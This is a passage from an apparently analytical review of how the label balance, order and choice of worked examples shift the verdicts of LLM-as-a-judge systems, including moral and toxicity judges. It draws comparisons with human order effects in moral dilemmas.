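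With four examples, the choice of examples mattered much less. Acceptance varied by only 4.2 points across S1, S2, S4 and S5 on the full NExT-QA test set, and by 2.1 points on MSVD-QA. S3 was 26 points above their average on NExT-QA and 15 points above it on MSVD-QA. This comparison is the best reason to attribute S3's higher acceptance to label balance, because replacing four examples with four others usually changed little.

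Recency bias is a serious alternative explanation for some of S3's effect, because S3 may have ended in an approval. The researchers kept the order of each set fixed from run to run, but the last verdict could still differ between sets. A set with three approvals and one rejection ends in an approval in three of its four possible orders. Separating the two biases would require testing a version of S3 that ends in its one rejection.

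### Can examples also make a judge stricter?

Ahmad and colleagues describe the bias as one-directional. They say that a skew towards approval inflates the acceptance rate, and that a reported accuracy "can be pushed up but not down". They limit this claim to the ratios they tested, and only one of their sets, S2, was skewed towards rejection. Acceptance with S2 was higher than the average for the balanced sets, by 2.75 points on NExT-QA and 0.25 on MSVD-QA, so the totals show no push towards rejection.

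Their explanation is that the judge already leans towards approval, so examples of approval push it further that way, while examples of rejection must first offset the lean. Some outside evidence supports such a lean in this model. *Supervision versus Demonstration-Based In-Context Learning for Multiword Expression Classification* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B still gave the positive label too often in a word-classification task, even with both positive and negative examples in its prompt.

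With balanced examples, the judge showed little sign of leniency. On NExT-QA, it approved slightly fewer answers (55.5% and 55.0%) than humans did (56.5%). On MSVD-QA, its approval rate was 2 points below the human rate with one balanced set and 2.5 points above it with the other. The human rate may be a little generous, because Claude sided with the more lenient annotator when it settled disagreements. A stricter human standard would make the judge look more lenient.

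A lean wouldn't be enough to explain the asymmetry anyway. A judge that approves 55% of answers has at least as much room to fall as to rise. What matters is how many cases lie close to the cut-off on each side. Suppose that a judge with balanced examples gives ten cases these log-odds of approval:

| Number of cases | Log-odds with balanced examples | After a shift of +1 | After a shift of −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
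| 5 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| 2 | −3 | −2 | −4 |
| **Acceptance rate** | **50%** | **80%** | **50%** |

The two shifts are equal and opposite, but only the shift towards approval changes any verdicts, because the borderline cases all start as rejections. If the three borderline cases started at +0.5, the same judge would become stricter after a shift of −1 but no more lenient after a shift of +1. In either batch, a large enough shift towards rejection would lower the acceptance rate. On this reading, the asymmetry comes from the batch of answers, not the judge. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that they did not record the probabilities of "Yes" and "No", which would show whether the NExT-QA answers were distributed like this.

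It would be something of a coincidence if both datasets had many borderline rejections and hardly any borderline approvals. Another possible explanation is the content of the examples. This prompt counted an indirect match as an approval, so the approvals in S3 may have included loose matches, which would make the judge more lenient. If the rejections in S2 were plain mismatches, they would not have made the judge stricter, because any judge would have rejected them anyway. If this explanation is right, three rejections of near misses could well make a judge stricter.

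Another result in the paper suggests that examples can lower acceptance. With no examples, the judge approved 77.7% of answers on the full MSVD-QA test set. With four examples, it approved between 66.4% and 68.5%, except with S3, which raised the figure to 82.7%. If the video model gave the same answers with and without examples, as the researchers report for their sample, the examples must have made the judge about ten points stricter. Otherwise, the change in the model's answers may have lowered acceptance.

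Experiments on other models suggest that the bias can work in both directions. GPT-3 followed whichever label was in the majority, and the effect in *BiasICL* was nearly linear.

### Judges that seldom reject

Ahmad and colleagues cite independent support from *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), a study of judges that approve almost everything. In the study, 14 language models wrote feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students. The same 14 models then judged whether each piece of feedback was valid. Human experts had labelled the feedback from six of the models. Most judges approved over 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. More than a quarter of the invalid items were approved by all 14 judges.

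High overall accuracy hid this weakness because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. A judge that approves 96% of valid feedback and rejects 25% of invalid feedback is right 90.7% of the time, whereas a judge that approved everything would be right 92.5% of the time.

These rates are close to those of Ahmad and colleagues' judge with S3, which had a sensitivity of 93.8% and a specificity of 24.1% on NExT-QA. With balanced examples, the specificity was 54% or 62%. Ahmad and colleagues use the Python study as evidence that judges naturally lean towards approval, but the judges in that study also had a worked example. It showed feedback on a student's failed attempt to swap two variables and gave that feedback the verdict "valid". Jain and colleagues included the example to show the output format and did not vary it, so their results can't separate a natural lean from one that the example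 induced.

The example can't fully explain the judges' leniency, because Gemini 2.5 Pro behaved differently from the others. It rejected 53.5% of the invalid feedback and approved 83.8% of the valid feedback. Running the judges again without the example, and then with an example of invalid feedback, would show how much of their leniency came from the prompt.

### Other judges and moral cases

An older experiment on essay scoring varied label balance more thoroughly and found much smaller effects. Yoshida (2024), in *The Impact of Example Selection in Few-Shot Prompting on Automated Essay Scoring*, had three versions of GPT-3.5 and three of GPT-4 score 72 essays by learners of English. The prompts with three examples covered all 27 sequences of high, medium and low scores, with three different sets of essays for each sequence. This design can separate the effect of the number of high or low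 examples from the effect of the last example's score.

The number of examples with each score had only a slight and inconsistent effect on GPT-3.5. Extra low-scored examples lowered the scores from its June 2023 version and raised those from its January 2024 version. The largest of these effects was about 0.03 points on a five-point scale for a typical change in the mix. The mix had no significant effect on GPT-4's scores. The score of the last example had a larger effect on GPT-3.5, which adds to the suspicion that the order of S3 contributed to its result.

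These models are now old, and although the effect on scores was small, it could be larger on yes-or-no verdicts, which can flip in borderline cases.

More recent judges also become more or less lenient depending on the prompt, though the evidence doesn't isolate the effect of the examples. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had ten current models check answers to difficult exam questions against a key. With a minimal prompt and no examples, 81.3% of the judges' errors were false approvals. A long prompt with 14 examples and detailed principles reduced that share to 52.4%, while accuracy hardly changed. The researchers did not vary the label balance, and the long prompt also contained strict instructions, such as to reject a whole answer for one critical error, so the examples may have contributed little to the reduction.

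The fall in leniency also involved few cases. The judges were right 96.5% of the time on average, or wrong on about 21 of 600 answers, so the change in their errors amounts to roughly six cases per judge. Verdicts were less stable on the 47 answers that Vaugrante and Hagendorff classed as ambiguous. Changing the level of detail in the prompt reversed 17.5% of those verdicts, compared with 2.5% overall. A set of moral dilemmas would probably contain a larger share of ambiguous cases, and a lopsided set of examples could skew verdicts more there.

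No published experiment appears to have varied the label balance of a moral or safety judge's worked examples. The nearest evidence is about models' biases on moral questions before they see any examples. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) tested ten frontier models on twenty moral dilemmas. A "yes" to a yes-or-no question may reflect the model's moral view, or a preference for affirmative verdicts, for the word itself or for the option printed first. To separate these influences, Huang switched between asking whether the model approved and whether it opposed, reversed the order of the options and replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels. The resulting bias measures run from −1 to +1, where zero means no bias.

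The models' biases differed in kind and direction. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning favored the word "no" (−0.70) but showed almost no preference between affirmative and negative verdicts. GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning had almost no preference for either word, but it favored the affirmative verdict by 0.42, even when other labels replaced "yes" and "no". Huang found some such bias in all 23 combinations of model and reasoning setting, so we can't assume that a moral judge has the lean towards approval described in Ahmad and colleagues' explanation.

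In the video-question experiment, "Yes" always meant approval, so three "Yes" examples could have made the judge more generous or just more inclined to write "Yes". To separate these explanations, the question has to vary between examples, sometimes asking whether the answer is acceptable and sometimes whether it is unacceptable. Three approvals and one rejection can then be written as two answers of "Yes" and two of "No". If the judge still approved more answers than it did with balanced verdicts, repetition of the majority word could not be the reason. Reversing the meaning throughout the prompt, so that "Yes" means "reject this answer", would not separate the explanations, because three approvals would become three answers of "No" and the judge would answer "No" more often under either one.

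## How much does the order of the examples matter?

The video-question experiment varied the mix of verdicts among a judge's examples but kept each set in one order, so it couldn't measure the effect of order. Most of the evidence on order comes from ordinary classification tasks, where researchers shuffle the same examples and compare the model's accuracy across orderings. No published experiment appears to have done this with a moral judge.

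### Twenty-four orders of four reviews

In *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them* (2021), Lu, Bartolo and colleagues tested models from the GPT-2 and GPT-3 families with four labelled film reviews as examples, two positive and two negative, in all 24 possible orders. Some orders gave an accuracy above 85%, while others gave about 50%, no better than guessing. With most of the low-accuracy prompts, the model returned one label far too often.

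Different orders fail with different models, so recency bias alone can't explain these failures. One order scored 88.7% with a GPT-2 model of 1.5 billion parameters and 51.6% with the 0.8-billion version. When Lu and colleagues ranked the 24 orders by accuracy for two sizes of GPT-3, the rankings had a correlation of only 0.05. The six possible sequences of labels, such as positive, negative, negative, positive, also had no consistent ranking across models. A developer therefore can't rely on an order that worked well with another model.

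Changing the order and choice of examples barely affected the largest GPT-3's accuracy on film reviews, which averaged 93.9% with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. The 2.7-billion-parameter version averaged 78.0%, with a standard deviation of 10.7 points. But when the task was to tell subjective sentences from objective ones, the large model's standard deviation was 7.3 points and the small model's only 2.9. The small model averaged 49.1% on that task, close to chance, so no order could make it much worse. Scale seems to reduce sensitivity to the examples on easy tasks, but that may not help with borderline moral cases.

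Lu and colleagues also proposed a way to choose an order without labelled test cases. The model writes its own test inputs and then labels them under each candidate order. The method keeps the four orders whose predicted labels have the highest entropy,

$$H = -\sum_{v} p_v \log p_v ,$$

where $p_v$ is the share of inputs that receive label $v$. Entropy is highest when all labels are equally frequent, so the method discards orders that make the model favor one label. Average accuracy over 11 datasets rose by 13% in relative terms. For a moral judge, the same method would favor orders with an acceptance rate near 50% on the generated cases, which is right only if about half of those cases deserve approval.

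### Order compared with selection

Developers usually put more effort into choosing examples than into arranging them. In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether this is justified, using GPT-5-nano, a small commercial model from OpenAI, and 14 open models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters. For each dataset, they built ten example sets, ran each set in ten orders, and measured accuracy on 500 test cases for each order. Five of the datasets were classification tasks with 4 to 14 labels, and each prompt had two examples per label. Two others, GSM8K and MATH, contained mathematics problems, and each prompt had eight worked solutions.

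Let $a_{i,j}$ be the accuracy with example set $i$ in order $j$, with $M$ sets and $P$ orders. Order sensitivity is the standard deviation across the orders of one set ($\mathrm{SD}_j$), averaged over the sets:

$$S_{\text{order}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i} \mathrm{SD}_j(a_{i,j}).$$

Selection sensitivity is the standard deviation across the sets in one order ($\mathrm{SD}_i$), averaged over the orders:

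$$S_{\text{selection}} = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{j} \mathrm{SD}_i(a_{i,j}).$$

To define "the same order" for sets of different examples, the researchers sorted each set by label and then alphabetically (only alphabetically for the mathematics problems), then applied the same shuffle to every sorted set.

Over all models and datasets, order sensitivity averaged 0.0197 and selection sensitivity 0.0225, or about 2.0 and 2.3 percentage points of accuracy. The ratio of selection to order averaged 1.09 on classification and 1.46 on mathematics. It varied a good deal between models:

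| Model | Order (points) | Selection (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B | 2.23 | 2.45 | 1.10 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 1.19 | 1.55 | 1.30 |
| Llama 3, 8B | 2.77 | 3.93 | 1.42 |
| Gemma-3, 27B | 1.57 | 2.62 | 1.67 |
| GPT-5-nano | 2.34 | 1.98 | 0.85 |

GPT-5-nano was the only model in the study that was clearly more sensitive to the order of the examples than to their selection. Most of its order sensitivity came from two tasks, sorting encyclopedia entries (6.1 points) and sorting news stories (3.8 points). Its sensitivity on the other three classification tasks was between 0.9 and 1.3 points. Order can therefore matter a lot on some tasks and barely at all on others, even when the average effect is two points.

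The two measures also overlap. Each accuracy can be split into four parts,

$$a_{i,j} = \mu + s_i + p_j + f_{i,j},$$

where $\mu$ is the overall average, $s_i$ is how good set $i$ is on average, $p_j$ is how good shuffle $j$ is on average, and $f_{i,j}$ is how well that shuffle happens to suit that set. Order sensitivity includes $p$ and $f$, while selection sensitivity includes $s$ and $f$. A large $f$ raises both figures and pulls their ratio towards 1. Alphabetical position is arbitrary, so there is little reason to expect a shuffle to be good for every set. If $p$ is zero, subtracting the squared sensitivities leaves a standard deviation of about 1.1 points for $s$, against 2.0 for the order within a set. On that assumption order mattered more than selection in this experiment. The subtraction is rough, because it uses averages over many models and datasets. In the classification tasks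 a shuffle also fixes the sequence of labels, so $p$ may be well above zero, and then $s$ would be larger too.

### Searching for a good order

Li and colleagues then tried to find good orders in advance. They drew up to 128 random orders, measured each on a development set (labelled cases kept apart from the test cases) and used the best one on the test set. On classification, trying 16 to 32 orders was enough to reach 98% of the accuracy of the order that did best on the test set, and about 250 development cases did as well as 1,000. The gain was usually a few points, but for Llama-3.1-8B on the encyclopedia task, the average order scored 32.6% and the chosen one 63.7%.

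The orders chosen for one dataset did no better than random orders on the other. Averaged over nine models, the best order for MATH scored 40.0% on GSM8K, the same as the average for random orders, while GSM8K's own best order scored 43.9%. The best order for GSM8K scored 14.5% on MATH, slightly below the random average of 14.8%.

This test was almost bound to fail because the mathematics examples have no labels. The researchers could transfer only an instruction such as "put the fifth example alphabetically first", which means nothing for a different set of problems. A sequence of verdicts, such as reject, approve, approve, reject, could in principle work for more than one set of moral cases, but the experiment didn't test that. The results from GPT-2 and GPT-3 suggest, however, that such a sequence wouldn't carry over between models.

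A developer of a moral judge could still search for the best order for one model and one set of examples. This requires a few hundred cases with agreed verdicts. If people disagree about the cases, the order chosen would be the one that best matches the views of whoever labeled them.

### Why small changes in accuracy can hide many flips

If the accuracies follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of two points, the best and worst of ten orders would be only about six points apart. The order can still change individual verdicts, because two orders can be equally accurate but right about different cases.

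If reversing the examples flips 60 of a judge's 500 verdicts, correcting 33 and making 27 wrong, then 12% of the verdicts change but accuracy rises by only 1.2 points. A shift towards leniency can also have little effect on accuracy when the test set has equal numbers of good and bad answers, because the judge approves more of the good answers but also more of the bad ones.

We can use the two-point standard deviation in accuracy to estimate how many verdicts could flip between two orders. The difference in accuracy between two orders has a standard deviation of about 2.8 points, or 14 cases in 500. If each flip is independent and as likely to correct a verdict as to spoil it, $N$ flips produce a net change with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{N}$. A typical net change of 14 cases therefore takes about 200 flips, or 40% of all verdicts. The real number could be far smaller. If nearly all the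 flips corrected verdicts, or nearly all spoiled them, little more than 14 would produce the same change. Li and colleagues measured only accuracy, so their results fit either possibility.

High accuracy limits how often verdicts can differ between two orders. When they differ on a yes-or-no case, one of them must be wrong, so the share of cases that flip can't exceed the sum of the two error rates. If the judge is 95% accurate under both orders, at most 10% of its verdicts can flip. At 70% accuracy the limit is 60%, and a judge of contested moral cases may well agree with its human labels no more than 70% of the time.

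Evidence from judges that compare two answers supports the assumption that flips from right to wrong and from wrong to right roughly cancel out. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) tested four judges by swapping the order of the two answers and changing nothing else. On pairs where the swap changed the preferred answer, the judges' original verdicts matched the reference only 47–51% of the time, compared with 60–69% on the other pairs. The swapped verdicts on the flipped pairs must therefore have matched it 49–53% of the time. If a fifth of all pairs flipped, the swap would change overall accuracy by at most a little over one point.

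*A, B, C, or Stable?* (2026) found a similar gap between flips and totals when it reordered the options in multiple-choice questions. With one way of asking the questions, a Llama model had a flip rate of 54.7%, and its success rate clearly depended on the position of the right option, with a spread of 5.56. Having the model reason first reduced the spread to 0.81 but left the flip rate at 53.3%, so the spread alone would have made the problem look nearly solved. Neither study reordered worked examples, so they show that many answers can flip with little effect on totals, but not how often reordering examples causes this.

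### Order when one verdict is in the majority

Lu and colleagues used two examples of each label, as did Li and colleagues. This kept label balance from confounding the results, but it also meant that neither experiment tested how order interacts with an uneven balance. With three approvals and one rejection, the position of the rejection might decide whether the majority has any effect. In the log-odds formula with the invented weights used earlier, the examples add 1.3 to the log-odds of approval if the rejection comes first and subtract 0.3 if it comes last. With the same weights, the total contribution of a balanced set averages zero over all possible orders.

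If that formula were exact, a researcher could measure the weights on balanced sets and use them to predict the results on uneven sets. But four balanced examples can never contain more than two identical verdicts in a row, whereas three approvals and a rejection often contain three. If a long run of approvals has an effect beyond the combined effects of the individual approvals, experiments with balanced sets will miss it. A direct test would take little work, because four examples with at least one verdict of each kind have only 14 possible sequences. Yoshida's essay-scoring experiment comes closest to such a test, but its judges gave scores instead of approving or rejecting.

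### Newer models

No 2026 experiment appears to have reordered a judge's worked examples. *Same Evidence, Different Answer* (2026) reordered examples for Google's Gemini Pro and Flash models on other tasks. A new order changed 0–0.5% of results on 200 school mathematics problems but 32–54% on 156 programming tasks. According to the paper, this is because a mathematics problem has one right answer while many different programs can solve the same task, so the examples may determine which program the model writes. Some of the changes may also be random variation. The paper claims this contrast only for Gemini. Moral cases, like the programming tasks, often have no single agreed answer, but two different programs can both solve a task, whereas a switch from approval to rejection reverses the judge's verdict.

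Order effects are much larger when current models have to summarise a long list of cases. In *Does Every Instance Count Equally?*, Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026) gave fifteen models lists of 2,000 short items, such as film reviews, and asked which of two labels applied to more of them. The majority label always applied to 1,100 items, or 55%. The researchers reordered the items to be judged, and the prompts contained no worked examples.

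Each model's accuracy differed by at least 40 percentage points between its best and worst order, and by about 90 for Gemma 4 26B and Llama 4 Maverick. The models generally did best when the majority items came first, and more than half of the models did worst when they were in the middle. The gaps are somewhat inflated, because Chen and colleagues picked the best and worst of seven orders after seeing the results, and each order had only ten runs per sample of items. But the advantage of putting the majority first was still visible with 100 items. Prompts that told the model to process every item didn't reliably help.

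The models' written reasoning suggests why. Chen and colleagues read 222 reasoning traces that led to wrong answers. In 72% of these traces, the model mainly discussed consecutive items from the start of the list, usually stopping within the first 200. A judge with four examples has no such difficulty, so the result is more relevant to prompts with hundreds of precedents, where it suggests that the earliest ones might count most. That would be the opposite of GPT-3's recency bias, but Qiu and colleagues also found that examples near the start had more influence on some newer models.

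Other undecided cases in the same prompt also affect a judge's verdicts. *Judged in Company* (2026) found that between 11.2% and 19.7% of verdicts changed when the judge received items in a batch instead of one at a time. Replacing the other items in the batch changed only about 0.8 to 1.6 percentage points more verdicts than reordering them did. This loosely resembles Li and colleagues' result, in that new material changed the output only slightly more than reordering the old material did. But the items in a batch have no verdicts attached, so there is even less reason for them to guide the judge.

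### Order effects in human moral judgment

People's moral verdicts depend on order too. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) gave philosophers and non-philosophers pairs of dilemmas in different orders. In the Switch case, someone diverts a runaway boxcar so that it kills one person instead of five. In the Push case, someone saves the five by pushing a man into the boxcar's path. 73% of philosophers rated the two acts as equally good or bad when Push came first, but only 54% did when Switch came first. The figures for people outside universities were 68% and 53%, so training in philosophy did not reduce the effect.

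Their 2015 follow-up, *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, had 497 respondents with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. When Push came first, 45% rated Push and Switch equally, compared with 24% when Switch came first. Neither a forced pause for reflection nor expertise on these dilemmas reduced the order effect.

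The effect of order depended mostly on the case. On a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad), the average rating of Switch rose from 3.2 when it came first to 4.2 when it came second, while Push moved only from 5.5 to 5.2. *Order effects in moral judgment* (2012) proposes a general rule that order affects judgments only of acts people normally accept, and only when an unacceptable act comes immediately before. The small change in Push doesn't quite fit this rule, but the asymmetry is clear enough. A judge that followed the rule would become stricter when the last example was a rejection, but hardly more lenient when it was an approval. The video-question judge showed the opposite asymmetry, moving towards approval but not towards rejection.

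Mihailov, Hannikainen and Wiegmann, in *Sacrificing objects instead of persons*, found order effects in people's judgments of dilemmas with very little emotional force. This is evidence against emotion as the explanation for the human effect, which would have given some reason to expect a smaller effect in a language model. They favor an explanation based on how people map the causal structure of one case onto the next. A language model could conceivably do something similar, though these experiments can't show that any model does.

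Two differences also limit the comparison between the human experiments and a judge's prompt. Respondents gave their own verdict on the earlier case and may have wanted to be consistent with it, whereas the verdicts in a judge's prompt come from somebody else. Respondents who rated Switch first also hadn't yet seen Push, so the two groups had different information when they answered. A judge gets all its examples before the new case, whatever their order.

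A closer parallel is a question about the doctrine of double effect, which respondents answered after seeing every dilemma. The doctrine holds that killing someone as a means is worse than causing a death as a side effect. *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (Schwitzgebel, 2012) reports that 62% of philosophers endorsed it if they had seen Switch before Push, and 46% if they had seen Push first. When the order of another pair of cases pushed responses in the same direction, the gap widened to 70% against 28%. The order of the cases therefore changed support for the principle, even though everyone had seen the same cases.

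That result did not replicate. In the follow-up, 59% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine with Switch first and 62% with Switch second. It also used different accompanying cases and asked half the respondents to reflect, and too few respondents answered under the original conditions for a fair comparison. The human evidence for order effects is therefore strong when people judge cases one after another, but weak when they have seen all the cases before answering, as a language-model judge has.

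Human annotators judge cases one after another, so order effects can enter the labels that developers use to check a judge. If every annotator sees the forged nursing reference just before the polite excuse for missing dinner, they may all be a little too hard on the excuse, and comparing their labels would not expose the error. Giving each annotator the cases in a different random order would at least keep the error from always affecting the same case.

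## How much does it matter which cases are shown?

Unlike reordering examples, replacing one can give the judge a good reason to change a verdict, because the new case may settle a question the principle left open. The size of a change alone therefore doesn't show whether it is a fault.

### Replacing one case in the small prompt

In the prompt about the friend's affair, the last worked example was a rejected advert for a car with failing brakes. Any of these could take its place:

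> **Case 4a.** A user knows that a supplier is cheating his business partner. The partner has asked him whether the accounts look all right. The user wants a reply that changes the subject, and the assistant writes a friendly one. Verdict: reject.
>
> **Case 4b.** A user is selling a flat with hidden damp and wants an advert that calls it dry. The assistant writes it. Verdict: reject.
>
> **Case 4c.** A user has gambled away the savings he shares with his wife. She has asked where he was last night, and he wants a message saying he was at work. The assistant writes it. Verdict: reject.

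All three cases are rejections in the same position, so the label balance and the order of verdicts don't change. Case 4a shows that an evasive answer to a direct question can count as harmful deception, which the principle left unclear. If the judge then rejects the tactful message to the friend's wife, it has followed a precedent. Case 4b makes the same point as the car advert, so it gives the judge no reason to change its verdict on the affair. Case 4c, like the affair, involves a wife, a secret and a message, but it is a plain lie with an obvious victim, which the principle already covered. A judge that became stricter about the affair after seeing 4c would probably be responding to those shared details.

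The verdict on the affair can't distinguish between these explanations, because all of them predict a rejection. An experimenter would need more new cases, preferably borderline ones, and would record how far the log-odds of each move towards rejection:

| New case | Judge now treats evasion as deception | Judge is reacting to marriage | Judge is stricter overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasive reply to a colleague who asks whether his job is safe | Moves | Stays | Moves |
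| White lie to a husband about the price of a coat | Stays | Moves | Moves |
| Cover letter that exaggerates an applicant's enthusiasm | Stays | Stays | Moves |

The last column describes a uniform shift if all three cases move by the same amount, while the other two columns describe case-specific shifts. The studies below didn't include such a set of test cases, so their results can be sorted only roughly, and some not at all.

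### Twenty decisions about kidneys

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) tested whether worked examples can teach a model one person's moral preferences. In an earlier study, 132 people had each made 40 choices about which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in age, drinking habits and number of dependents. The researchers showed a model 20 of one person's choices and asked it to predict the other 20 as if it were that person. They also asked for predictions without examples. For comparison, they fitted a decision tree and a small neural network to the same 20 choices.

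| Predictor | Accuracy without examples | Accuracy with 20 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 64.2% | 64.1% |
| GPT-4o | 60.5% | 57.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 59.9% | 54.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 59.9% | 61.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58.5% | 64.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 56.3% | 57.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56.2% | 58.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 53.5% | 51.0% |
| Decision tree | – | 76.6% |
| Small neural network | – | 82.4% |

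Four models improved and four got worse, and the average fell from 58.6% to 58.4%. When people could also choose to flip a coin, the average rose from 46.5% to 47.8%. The neural network predicted more than 80% of the remaining choices, so the 20 choices clearly contained enough information. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained the most in both versions, and newer models may do even better.

The problem seems to be learning from the prompt, rather than the preferences themselves. Dickerson and colleagues also fine-tuned some models (adjusted their weights) on 3,960 choices pooled from all 132 people. This raised Gemma 3 27B's score from 56.1% to 72.1% on a slightly different test. The comparison with prompting is rough because fine-tuning used far more data and targeted the whole group instead of one person.

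Examples that barely improve a model's accuracy may still change many of its verdicts. Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy was almost identical with and without examples, but changes from wrong to right can offset changes from right to wrong, so anywhere between 0.1% and 72% of its predictions could have changed. The study doesn't report how many did. It also gave each model only one set of examples per person, so it can't show how much the results depend on which 20 choices the model sees. The models ran at temperature 1, so random sampling alone would have changed some predictions.

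Imitating a person is also a different task from judging. These prompts had no written principle, so the examples were the only guide to what the person valued. A judge with a clear principle has less to learn from its examples. But if the principle is vague, whoever wrote it may be relying on the examples to convey a particular view of deception or harm, and these results suggest that 20 examples may not be enough.

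### Earlier cases in the same conversation

The kidney study also shows that earlier cases can change a model's moral choices. In the main experiments, the models answered a series of questions in one conversation, with their previous answers still in the prompt. These answered questions resemble worked examples, except that the verdicts are the model's own.

When the researchers asked each of 14 questions in a fresh conversation instead, Claude 3.5 Haiku preferred a different patient in about five and Gemini 2.0 Flash in about four. Gemini 2.5 Pro never changed its preference, and the other models changed theirs in one or two questions. Shuffling the questions within one conversation changed about six of Gemini 2.0 Flash's preferences and no more than two of any other model's. Changes in only one or two questions may not mean much, since changing only the temperature also altered the majority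 choice in two questions for most models.

Nearly all the changes occurred when the patients had different numbers of dependents, an attribute on which the models disagreed with one another from the start. This alone doesn't show that the shift is case-specific, because a uniform shift would also mostly affect close calls. When the model chooses between two patients instead of approving or rejecting, a uniform shift is a lean towards whichever patient is labelled Patient A.

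A second experiment, with 28 comparisons between types of patient, gives clearer evidence. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku gave light drinking priority over youth when their earlier answers were in the prompt, but did the reverse in fresh conversations. This is a case-specific shift, because it helps young heavy drinkers and hurts old light drinkers wherever they appear in the prompt. In fresh conversations, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro instead chose Patient A when a young heavy drinker competed with an old light drinker in the same state of health. Neither result involves verdicts supplied by a prompt's author, but both suggest that previous cases can affect which value a model puts first when two conflict.

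### Choosing examples that people disagree about

Caselli and Plaza-del-Arco (2025), in *Learning from Disagreement*, tested whether harder cases make better examples for judging toxic language. They might, because a judge needs the most guidance on hard cases. Six open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters judged social-media posts from five datasets. Depending on the dataset, they decided whether each post was sexist, hateful or offensive. Each prompt contained 20 labelled posts as examples, ten toxic and ten not.

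The researchers estimated each post's difficulty from how much its labellers disagreed. They built "difficult" example sets from the posts with the most disagreement, "ambiguous" sets from posts near the middle of the range, and random sets from posts chosen without regard to difficulty. They presented each set in two orders, one with all the non-toxic posts first and one shuffled.

The researchers measured performance with macro-F1, the average of one score for the toxic class and one for the non-toxic class. Each score runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed posts and false alarms. Averaged over all models and datasets, the six combinations of set and order scored between 0.667 and 0.683, compared with 0.572 without examples. Ambiguous examples in grouped order did best, and the paper recommends ambiguous examples overall. The evidence for this is weak, because the best and worst combinations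 differ by only 0.016 and the researchers don't report repeating the experiment with new sets of each kind. Part of the gain over prompts without examples came from getting answers in the required format. Without examples, Qwen2.5-72B often failed to use that format, and the researchers counted every failure as "not toxic".

These averages conceal large changes in how severe the models were. The paper doesn't report how many posts each model flagged as toxic, but the number can be calculated from the published scores. Let $TP$ be the toxic posts that the model flagged, $TN$ the non-toxic posts that it passed and $E$ its errors of both kinds. The scores for the two classes are

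$$F_{+} = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+E}, \qquad F_{-} = \frac{2\,TN}{2\,TN+E}.$$

The MD dataset, which covers offensive tweets about American politics and COVID-19, has 3,057 test posts, so $TP + TN + E = 3057$. Solving these three equations gives the three unknowns, and the number of posts flagged can then be calculated from the known number of offensive posts. The table shows the share of posts flagged with the examples in grouped order. Human annotators labelled 33% of the posts offensive.

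| Model | Ambiguous examples | Difficult examples | Random examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 57% | 46% | 49% |
| Llama-3-8B | 53% | 36% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35% | 31% | 46% |
| Llama-3-70B | 49% | 42% | 58% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 55% | 53% | 63% |

The table omits the sixth model, Qwen2.5-3B, because it gave no usable answer for up to half of the posts. Every prompt in the table had ten examples of each label and put the offensive ones last, so neither label balance nor label order can explain the differences between columns. All five models flagged the fewest posts when shown the difficult examples. The difficult sets included nasty-looking posts labelled "not offensive", which may have raised the models' threshold for what counts as offensive.

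A different set of examples can change many verdicts while changing the macro-F1 score only slightly. Llama-3-8B scored 0.690 with the ambiguous examples and 0.669 with the difficult ones. But it flagged 53% of the posts with the ambiguous examples and 36% with the difficult ones, so at least 17% of its verdicts changed.

The odds ratio, used earlier for the video-question judge, was about 8.6 with the ambiguous examples and 4.4 with the difficult ones. A uniform shift should have left it roughly constant, so the difficult examples made the model worse at telling the two kinds of post apart as well as more lenient. Lowering the threshold again would fix only the leniency.

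Order had an even larger effect on the same model. Shuffling the ambiguous examples raised the share of posts that Llama-3-8B flagged from 53% to 76% and lowered its score to 0.546. The share rose from 54% to 72% with the random examples, but only from 36% to 39% with the difficult ones, so the effect of order can depend on which cases are in the prompt. The increase is surprising because the grouped prompts ended in ten offensive posts, and recency bias should have made the model flag more posts before the shuffle. Four of the five models in the table flagged more posts when the ambiguous examples were shuffled.

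Reordering the examples looks closer to a uniform shift than replacing them does. Llama-3-8B's odds ratio rose from 8.6 to about 16 when the order changed, but the second figure depends on only about 32 missed posts and assumes that log-odds follow a logistic distribution. If they follow a bell curve instead, most of the change comes from a shift in threshold.

These calculations call for caution. Some results in the paper's main table are identical for different models or example sets, possibly because of copying errors, so the pattern across models deserves more weight than any single figure. More importantly, all five models saw the same difficult posts, so the results may not apply to difficult posts in general. Another 20 equally contested posts might have made the models stricter. The video-question judge's acceptance rate also varied widely with the choice of a single example, and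 nobody had picked those examples for their difficulty.

### Examples that come with a score

Many judges give scores instead of approving or rejecting. For these judges, an example can set the scale by showing what deserves a 4 out of 5. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, report that adding one example of a particular score to a judge of a financial-advice assistant had the unwanted effect of changing the scores of unrelated answers. Developers would most want to measure this effect, but the paper mentions it only as the reason for the study and gives no figures. We therefore can't tell whether the shift was uniform or varied from answer to answer.

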